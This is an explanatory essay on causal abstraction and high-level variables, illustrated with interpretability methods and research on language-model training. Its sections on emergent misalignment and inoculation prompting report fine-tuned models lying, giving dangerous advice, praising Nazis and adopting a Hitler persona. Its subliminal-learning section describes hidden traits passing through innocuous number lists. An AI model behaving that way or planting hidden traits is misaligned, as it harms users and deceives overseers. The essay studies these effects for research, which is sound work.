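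Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat measures like these as cases of one general formula, in which the user chooses a distance, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic such as the mean. One of their examples is a model of addition that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25, it adds 10 and 20 to get 30, which matches the true sum of 37 rounded down. For 17 + 25, it again gets 30, but the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The model's error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and 0 otherwise. Its mean error is therefore 4.5 and its worst error is 10.

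The low-level model may also be approximate, and τ can then shrink or magnify its errors. If an engineer counts one unit of scraped code as reviewed, the total is still correct. But if the high-level variable records only whether a score reaches 60, a one-point error at the low level can turn a fail into a pass. Beckers and colleagues prove that the high-level error is at most the low-level error multiplied by the largest factor by which τ magnifies differences.

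### A logic circuit in a neural network

Neural networks suit this kind of testing because researchers can record and set every internal number exactly, which they can't do with brains or the weather. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would implement a logic circuit.

The circuit takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It has three further variables:

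- B₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

For example, the input (0, 0, 1, 1) contains two matching pairs, so C is 1. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) contains only one matching pair, so C is 0. Psychologists use a version of this task, with pictures in place of digits, to test whether children and animals can recognise relations between relations.

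The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and replaces a negative result with 0. The first two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the first two inputs are equal, both units are 0. If the inputs differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The next two units do the same for x₃ and x₄. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the next two, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a pair that differs. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

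Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The abstraction map groups the first two units into B₁, which is 1 when they are equal. It groups the next two into B₂ in the same way, omits the second layer, and assigns C the value 1 when Y is 0.

| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | p | q | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Equal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
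| Equal | Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows that the network gives the right answer for every input. To find out whether it uses B₁ and B₂ to do so, we have to intervene on the units that supposedly represent them.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention sets an internal variable in one run to the value it takes on another input. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1), which makes the first two units 0 and 0. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), those units would be 1 and 0. We copy these values into the first run and change nothing else. Now p is 1 and q is 0, so Y is 0.01 and C is 0. In the circuit, the matching intervention changes B₁ from 1 to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, so C is again 0. Any interchange intervention on B₁ or B₂ leads to one of the four rows of the table, so the two levels always agree.

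The copied values need to come from a real run. Suppose we set both of the first two units to 3 while the second pair of inputs is equal. The units are equal, so a map that checked only for equality would give B₁ the value 1, and the circuit would make C equal to 1. But p is now 6, so Y is 0.06, which maps to C = 0. No input makes the network produce this pair of values, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave τ undefined for such internal values. A successful test supports the abstraction only for states the network can reach from its inputs, not for other states that a fault or a later edit might cause.

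Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well a proposed match holds. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The hand-built network scores 100 percent. If we copied each value only from a run on the same input, the interventions would change nothing, and the measure would reduce to ordinary accuracy.

A second circuit in the 2025 paper shows why ordinary accuracy isn't enough. It has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another that computes the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies the second variable. This circuit gives the right answer for all sixteen inputs, but its first variable affects nothing. If we match that variable with B₁, an interchange intervention on it never changes the output. In the original circuit, the same intervention changes the output whenever the two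 inputs have different values of B₁. This happens half the time for inputs chosen at random, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 50 percent.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units, so researchers usually re-describe the activations before trying to match the network to an algorithm. If there is no limit on how they can re-describe the activations, they can match almost any network to any algorithm.

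### Choosing among sound levels

Several levels can pass the consistency test at once. The finest description always passes, since every model is an exact transformation of itself. If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third, so a system can have a series of sound descriptions, each coarser than the one before.

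We can count the sound variables in the data-mix example. If we keep the exact score, a grouping of the nine mixes gives a sound variable if it never puts mixes with different scores together. Under the even rule, we can group the three mixes with a total of 2 in five ways, from all separate to all together. We can group the two mixes with a total of 1 in two ways, and the same is true of the two with a total of 3. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 sound variables, of which T is the coarsest. Under the uneven rule there are only four, and T is not among them.

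The consistency condition doesn't rank the twenty. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* says it offers no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and suggests that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one. According to Lorenz and Tull, researchers also don't agree on which relation in the series suits which situation. The other views can supply a ranking. Fang and Zhang would choose T because it is the coarsest of the twenty, and Gebharter and Eronen's measure of proportionality would also favour it. A sceptic could accept all twenty and attribute any preference to convenience.

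An engineer who doesn't know which rule holds has a reason to prefer the full mix, which is sound under both.

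## Does setting a high-level variable have one effect or several? Evidence from model training

In the data-mix example, we can list every realisation of a total and check whether they all give the same score. Nobody can do this for a real training run, because the descriptions engineers use, such as "more code" or "a lower learning rate", each cover a vast number of possible low-level changes. Since 2025, researchers have found several cases where changes fitting the same description had very different effects.

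### What we can infer when an intervention is ambiguous

In the cholesterol example from Spirtes and Scheines, setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on heart disease, because HDL and LDL act in opposite directions. They also ask what researchers who didn't know that the total had two parts could learn from observational data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases. Disease 1 depends only on HDL, and Disease 2 depends only on LDL.

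Some algorithms infer causes from patterns of correlation. In this case, total cholesterol correlates with both Disease 1 and Disease 2, but the two diseases don't correlate with each other. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, then whatever links it to Disease 2 would also link the two diseases, so such an algorithm infers that total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. This is wrong, because total cholesterol can go from low to high only if HDL rises, which makes Disease 1 much more likely. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous interventions returns "can't tell" instead. It rules out an effect for two of the twelve ordered pairs of the four measured variables, down from six.

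Allowing for ambiguity doesn't always rule out so many inferences. In the second example, where both realisations of "medium" carry the same risk of heart disease, the modified algorithm can still infer the effect of total cholesterol on the disease, which is the rate of heart disease observed at each total.

The data can distinguish these two situations if some measured variable tracks the hidden difference. Among people with medium cholesterol, those with Disease 1 are more likely to have high HDL. We can calculate from the first example's figures that 36 percent of them have heart disease, compared with 77 percent of those without Disease 1. In the second example, the rate is 30 percent in both groups. If another variable still predicts the outcome when we hold the high-level variable constant, the high-level variable may be leaving out a relevant detail.

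Statisticians make a parallel assumption when they estimate a treatment's effect. Under Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption, each person has only one potential outcome for each treatment. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, this requires that the treatment has the same effect however the person came to receive it, and that other people's treatments make no difference. The first requirement fails if a treatment has hidden versions with different effects. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months and others continue, and some also use formula, so "starting" may not have a single effect on a baby's weight at three months.

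An estimate can still be useful when a treatment has hidden versions. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to define a treatment's effect for a stated distribution of versions, and describe some settings in which ignoring the versions causes no error.

### Which model wrote the numbers?

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further) on 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers could change the model's favourite animal. We might expect this training to change how the model continues lists of numbers and little else. They called the effect subliminal learning.

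*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers containing anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. The student is often more likely than before to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's experiments with wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent.

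"Fine-tune on 10,000 lists of numbers" is therefore an ambiguous intervention. The lists could come from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves or from an ordinary model, and a person reading them would see no relevant difference. To predict the student's preferences, the engineer also has to know which model generated the lists.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed between copies of the same base model but not between models that had started from different random weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. If J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights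 in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's in that step, and they move closer whenever Jd isn't zero, even if the training data have nothing to do with cats. This isn't guaranteed if the two models start with different weights.

Researchers disagreed about whether a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that it is, because two networks trained separately would not develop the same links between a preference and small shifts in the choice of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this claim in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using the small open Pythia models and changing one shared property at a time. Each student had a control trained on lists from a model with no added preference.

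| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median gain over matched control in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

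Every row has far more successful runs than chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, although sharing one made it much larger in these experiments. But when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, instead of from finished lists, pairs with a shared starting point had no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a simple summary of the lists could predict the effect. They replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began its lists with each number. These artificial lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family of open models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The detail that matters thus seems to differ between models. The strength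 of the teacher's own preference isn't enough to predict the effect either. Teachers trained to prefer bears on documents with the key statements at the start were about as biased as those trained on documents with the statements at the end, but passed on much less of the preference.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. The 50.4 percent result for wolves came from a test with the same opening instructions as in training, and it fell to 12.9 percent without them. Tang and colleagues have since found the effect when training all the weights, so it isn't only a product of LoRA. But its sensitivity to the details of training is further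 evidence that the coarse description is inadequate.

The effect also extends beyond preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to predict the outputs of a small random network with 420 parameters, and a student model acquired some of this ability by training on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a trait can pass from a judge model to a student through the judge's scores, even though the student trains only on its own writing.

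### Why did the user want insecure code?

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The resulting model gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, and this rose to 65 percent when the questions were worded more like a coding task.

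*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the two comparison datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests.

The second comparison is a clear example of Woodward's test for a high-level variable. The insecure code and its amount stayed the same, but changing the stated purpose changed the effect. The amount of insecure code therefore has no determinate effect on how the model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason for its answer.

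In a follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues found that an innocent purpose may hide part of the effect instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the same educational dataset. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when they presented each question as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. The result was much weaker for GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent.

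They also diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, the figure rose to 25 percent. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

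In these cases, the high-level descriptions of both the cause and the effect fail. "The model is aligned" can be true on one set of questions and false on another, so an engineer has to specify the context in which the model will work. Finding the right context to test is hard without knowing what was in the training data, because few people would think to test a chatbot's alignment with questions about fishing.

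### Adding one sentence to the training data

If the reason for an answer changes what a model learns from it, developers might be able to supply that reason themselves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour before each training example, then remove it when they test the model. In a simple experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to write in capitals, somewhat less consistently, but it almost always answered in English when tested.

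The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including the insecure code. Misalignment on other topics fell sharply for all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. To check that the prompt's meaning mattered, they compared a prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error with a similarly worded placebo that mentioned no error. Only the first worked. They suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour during training.

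Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait in the original model, the more it tends to suppress that trait after training, so developers can partly predict which prompts will work. In one test, a well-chosen prompt let a model learn to be playful from examples that were both playful and brief, while picking up almost none of the brevity. A prompt that brought out the trait too strongly could push the model past neutral, toward the opposite trait.

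The follow-up again found that the effect was conditional. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers when a question had the same unusual formatting as those 90 examples. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. But when they gave the models that sentence at test time, the rate was close to 100 percent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many answers.

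The description "train on these answers" does not specify a single effect, because the effect also depends on the sentence placed before the answers. Including that sentence in the description helps, but the effect still depends on the prompt the model receives later and on how the examples were produced. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberate lies it had written itself, 11.6 percent of its answers under the training prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the lies.

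### The same weights with different probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For speed, developers usually generate the answers with one piece of software and update the model's weights with another. Both load the same weights, so they should give the same probability for each token, the unit of text the model writes at each step.

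The generation and training software don't quite agree, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The two programs order their sums differently and often use different routines. They can also disagree because converting an answer to text and back can change its tokens, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

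Most, but not all, of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a mathematical answer that began "The problem states". The generation software ranked "that" as the most likely next token, while the training software ranked a colon and a line break first.

To measure the consequences, the researchers built generation software that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training software. They then ran the same training with their software and with vLLM, a widely used program for generating answers, on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. With vLLM, the average training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With matching probabilities, it rose to 0.753. The final scores on problems from a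 mathematics competition were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with matching probabilities.

The high-level variable that failed here was "train the model on its own answers with these weights", which left out a low-level fact, the probability that the generation software had assigned to each token. A separate experiment suggests how the damage happens. During the first ten steps of training on school mathematics, 17.3 percent of the changes to token probabilities went in the wrong direction, as judged by the scores, compared with none when the matching software was used.

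There are two kinds of remedy. One is to correct for the difference by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by

k = p / q,

where p is the probability from the training software and q is the probability from the generation software. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same numerical disagreement matters more for unlikely tokens. If r is the training software's odds for a token divided by the generation software's odds, then

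k = p + (1 − p)r.

When r is 3, a token with p = 0.2 has a k of 2.6, while one with p = 0.99 has a k of 1.02. The correction is right on average, but a few very large values of k can make the updates very noisy. The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where a rounding error can send a token to different subnetworks. Developers therefore cap k or discard the answers with the largest disagreements. In a test on a smaller model, doing both almost matched the run with identical probabilities.

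The other remedy is to remove the difference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) used matching routines to get identical probabilities, and found that training was faster and reached higher rewards. A less demanding option, according to *FP8-RL* (2026), is to use a number format with finer rounding in both programs, which makes the difference much smaller. If the probabilities are identical, "train the model on its own answers" is again an accurate description, and engineers can ignore the order of the sums. Other faults in generation software can also matter after training, when the software serves answers to users.

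### A learning rate that keeps its effect

Choosing a better variable can sometimes avoid the problem. Developers used to search for a good learning rate for each new model, because a value that worked on a small model could ruin the training of a larger one.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a layer has n units, and each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of their values. One step of Adam, the training method from the first section, changes each weight by about the learning rate η. If the values are around 1 and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by about nη. With the same learning rate of 0.001, this is a modest change of 0.1 when the layer has 100 units, but a huge change of 10 when it has 10,000.

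In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parametrisation, which adjusts for this. For most layers, it sets the learning rate to η = c / n, where c is a base rate the engineer chooses and n is the width. It also rescales the starting weights and the output layer. With c = 0.1, the sum changes by about 0.1 in both networks. In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues reported tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run.

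In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues compared four schemes, including the maximal update parametrisation, on models of up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that all four could carry a learning rate from narrow models to wide ones, and that a standard scheme with a separate rate for each layer did better than the maximal update parametrisation. The basic calculation also covers only width, so a good base rate may still change with the number of layers, the batch size or the length of training.

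The learning rate failed as a high-level variable when engineers compared models of different widths, because its effect also depended on the width. The base rate worked much better. Width still matters, but the software uses it to calculate the learning rate, so the engineer no longer has to. Using the base rate resembles causal feature learning, which also groups low-level states by their effects.

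### How typical are these cases?

A sceptic could reply that most of these experiments are artificial. Developers rarely train one model on random numbers from another that was told to love wolves, and they don't fill datasets with unexplained security flaws. Even in the laboratory, the effects can be weak or absent. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning for dolphins in one model and none at all in another, Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues often got their strongest results between different Pythia models only after long training that also damaged the student models' general language ability.

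Coarse descriptions did predict some effects in these experiments. Long training on number lists damaged the Pythia students' language ability to a similar degree whether or not the teacher loved an animal. "Many passes over lists of numbers" was therefore enough to predict that damage, though not the favourite animal. Similarly, training on the poisonous fish recipes didn't reduce GPT-4o's accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness. A developer who checked only general measures like these would have found nothing wrong with the coarse description.

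The reply is weakest for the numerical mismatch, which arose unintentionally in ordinary training software. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has also begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, after finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in a realistic reinforcement learning setting. Training one model on another's output is common too, although the animal experiments don't measure how often unwanted traits pass between models in practice.

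Nobody has tested a random sample of training changes, so we can't say what share of coarse descriptions work. Failures are probably overrepresented among published cases, because a surprising failure is more interesting than a routine success. But a description can also seem to work only because nobody has measured the effect where it fails.

Coarse descriptions may also work because the low-level details rarely change. A team that always uses the same data source and software is in the same position as the engineer whose only supplier sold reviewed and scraped code in equal amounts. Past results are a good guide to future ones until the source changes.

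## Which mappings between levels should count? Evidence from neural networks

Engineers planning a training run start with a high-level variable such as "more code" and have trouble listing its realisations. Researchers who study a trained neural network start with the low-level variables instead. These are the network's activations, the numbers its units compute for each input, and researchers can record or change any of them. They have no ready-made list of high-level variables, so they have to propose some and then look for them in the activations.

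Being able to observe every part of a system doesn't guarantee that researchers can work out its high-level organisation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, recall that Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording once applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The methods didn't recover the chip's high-level organisation, even though Jonas and Kording had complete access to it and its designers had given it a modular structure.

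### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network described earlier, each high-level variable had its own pair of units. But Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task of comparing pairs, no groups of units matched the circuit's variables. A match appeared only after researchers rotated the activations.

Researchers look for high-level variables in a neural network using alignment maps, which are invertible re-descriptions of the network's activations. Rotation is one kind of alignment map. Suppose the sum of two units' activations carries a high-level variable, and their difference carries something else. Rotating the original axes by 45 degrees gives the sum and the difference, apart from scale. One input gives activations of 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Another gives 1 and 5, so the sum is 6. To give the first run the second run's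 value of the variable, we raise the sum to 6 and keep the difference at 2, which makes the activations 4 and 2. Neither number occurred in the second run, so we couldn't have made this change by copying whole units' activations from that run.

Distributed alignment search, which a team led by Atticus Geiger introduced, finds a suitable map by training one:

1. Researchers choose an algorithm that the network might be using, one of the algorithm's variables, and a layer of the network. They reserve some of the new coordinates for that variable.
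2. They take two inputs, run the algorithm on the first with the variable set to its value on the second, and record the output.
3. They make the matching change in the network. They re-describe the activations from both runs, copy the reserved coordinates from the second run into the first, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. If the network's output differs from the algorithm's, they adjust the map. The network's own weights stay the same.

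After repeating this for many pairs of inputs, researchers measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. During the search, they treat agreement between the outputs as sufficient evidence and don't separately check what the reserved coordinates represent.

How well the outputs agree depends on how flexible the map is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of map on a small network that had learned to compare pairs with over 99 percent accuracy. The last column gives the results for two algorithms that check whether one or both pairs match.

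| Alignment map | Where it looks for a variable | Match with the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no re-description) | Groups of neurons | Generally the worst |
| Rotation | Directions, which can combine many neurons | Much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones |
| Reversible neural network | Any pattern the added network can express | Nearly perfect in every layer |

With rotations, the variables seem easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third, but this difference disappears when the most flexible map is used.

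### Matching a network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map always exists if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. All strings of text form such a list.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At each layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
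- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives the same output as the algorithm for every input.

The last assumption requires the algorithm to solve the same task as the network. But many algorithms can solve any given task, and the theorem covers all of them. If the maps are unrestricted, we therefore cannot infer from a perfect score which algorithm the network uses.

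Such a map exists because we can build one that works like a huge lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. The activations identify the input, so the map can work out the variable's value, put it in the first new coordinate, and use the other coordinates to record which input the network received. If we then copy the first coordinate from a run where its value was different, we get a combination that no input produces. The map must convert this combination back into activations, and since nothing so far has determined which ones, we can choose activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

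The assumptions are fairly realistic. The researchers prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly lose no information if their weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but real language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained maps. The most flexible maps reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on the task of comparing pairs, in networks with random weights. The researchers then studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical test sentence introduced Juana and Kristi and ended with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first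 or second.

The flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy in models of every size before any training. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet they matched the algorithm perfectly with random weights and somewhat less well after training. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage.

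A model with random weights can't have learned to keep track of givers. But its activations differ from sentence to sentence, so a flexible map can compute the variable from them and then produce activations that lead to the right name. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researchers meant to find in the model.

On the task of comparing pairs, no map got much above 50 percent for a third algorithm, which stored the first object and then computed the answer. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small, since other tests suggested that the first object could be identified from the activations. Their evidence therefore shows that false matches can be easy to find, but not that every match the theorem allows can be found in practice.

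### Restricting maps and testing their predictions

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training much as the model's own accuracy did, which we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

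A restriction to linear maps also assumes that networks store variables linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an exception in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a stored vector identified the symbol, and its length gave the symbol's position. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, but linear maps would miss any that exist.

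According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps. They illustrate the difficulty with the second circuit from their earlier example, which records whether the first pair matches (D₁) but never uses D₁ to compute its final answer (D₂). If we define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, then B₂ tells us whether the second pair matches. Described in terms of D₁ and B₂, the circuit is identical to the original one, which does use both comparisons. But setting the first comparison to 1, a simple intervention in this description, requires rewriting part of the real circuit. We must set D₁ to 1 and also replace the equation for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair.

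One proposal is to judge mappings between levels by how well they help us generalise and predict. This can favour a simple algorithm that a network follows almost perfectly over a complicated one that fits every output. Suppose a network that tests whether two items are equal treats one unequal pair as equal. The simple algorithm lets us call that a mistake, and it may be more useful for predicting what the network does next.

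Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested whether it generalised to sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the giver. The theorem does not cover performance on new inputs, and a lookup table would fail this kind of test.

### How gender can seem to control a verb

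Linear maps can also produce false matches, and some of these generalise. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join two causally unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when activations are moved along it. Joined together, they look like a single variable that links the property to the output.

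The main example is about grammar. In English, a verb's form depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, not on the subject's gender. Both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" take "is". Suppose we add a neuron to a language model whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. No later part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before.

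We can now find a map that makes gender appear to control the verb. Let g be the activation of the new neuron and n the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose the verb is singular when n is below 0 and plural when n is above 0, and that n is −0.5 for both subjects. As before, we re-describe the activations using the sum and difference of g and n. We then replace the sum in the run about the man with the sum from the run about the woman.

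| Run | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The model uses "is" when it runs on the input about the woman, but the intervention changes the verb to "are", as if the model used a plural verb for women. The intervention turned a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number, although nothing in the model connects the two.

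A rotation works here because n is close to 0. If n were −2 for both subjects, no rotation could change the verb, because none can raise n by more than 1 in this example. Linear maps that also stretch the activations have no such limit. If we copy one new coordinate from a source run into a base run, the result is

new activations = base + [r · (source − base)] w,

where r is the direction the coordinate measures and w is the direction in which changing it moves the activations. For a rotation, r and w are the same. For other invertible linear maps, they can differ as long as r · w = 1. We can therefore let r measure only gender and let w combine one unit of gender with λ units of number. Going from the man to the woman changes g by 2, so it changes n by 2λ. With λ = 2, n rises from −2 to 2 and the verb becomes plural. Copying the coordinate from one sentence about a man to another changes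 nothing.

*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs by the chosen property, and another must control the output. Inputs that share the property must also lie close enough together along the first direction that a map strong enough to change the output between groups doesn't change it within a group. A second theorem gives stricter conditions for rotations. Neither theorem requires a causal connection between the two directions.

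### Case studies in grammar and arithmetic

Real language models often have directions that separate sentences by properties irrelevant to the task, though they don't contain an unused neuron for gender. To test whether such directions are enough, the researchers looked for a link from gender to verb number in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They trained rotations of the activations, and maps that rotated the activations and then stretched two of the new coordinates. The maps with stretching had a strong effect on sentences outside the training set, stronger than that of the rotations.

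Results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the intervention multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb form by about 17 with maps that allowed stretching and about 8 with maps that didn't, using the best layer for each. The two kinds of map did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium, where the researchers suggest that rotations may also have found false matches.

This false match would mislead no one, since nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The second case is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. An existing benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models do the same. If they do, then copying the "no carry" value from a model's computation of 18 + 11 into its computation of 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

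Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 percent of such sums right, but earlier researchers couldn't find the carry variable in it using rotations. Adding the stretch made the interventions work. On interchange accuracy alone, a slightly better tool would seem to have found the variable.

Further tests suggest otherwise. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. They could also make the same carry signal change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy. There is no reason for a carry to change the answer by 3 or 7, so finding a map that makes it change the answer by 10 is poor evidence that the model carries.

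The removal test isn't conclusive by itself, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also acknowledge that Llama may store a real carry variable non-linearly. Their results undermine one piece of evidence for the variable without showing that it doesn't exist.

They also propose detecting false matches by moving the activations around the two dimensions and recording how the output changes. In both case studies, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

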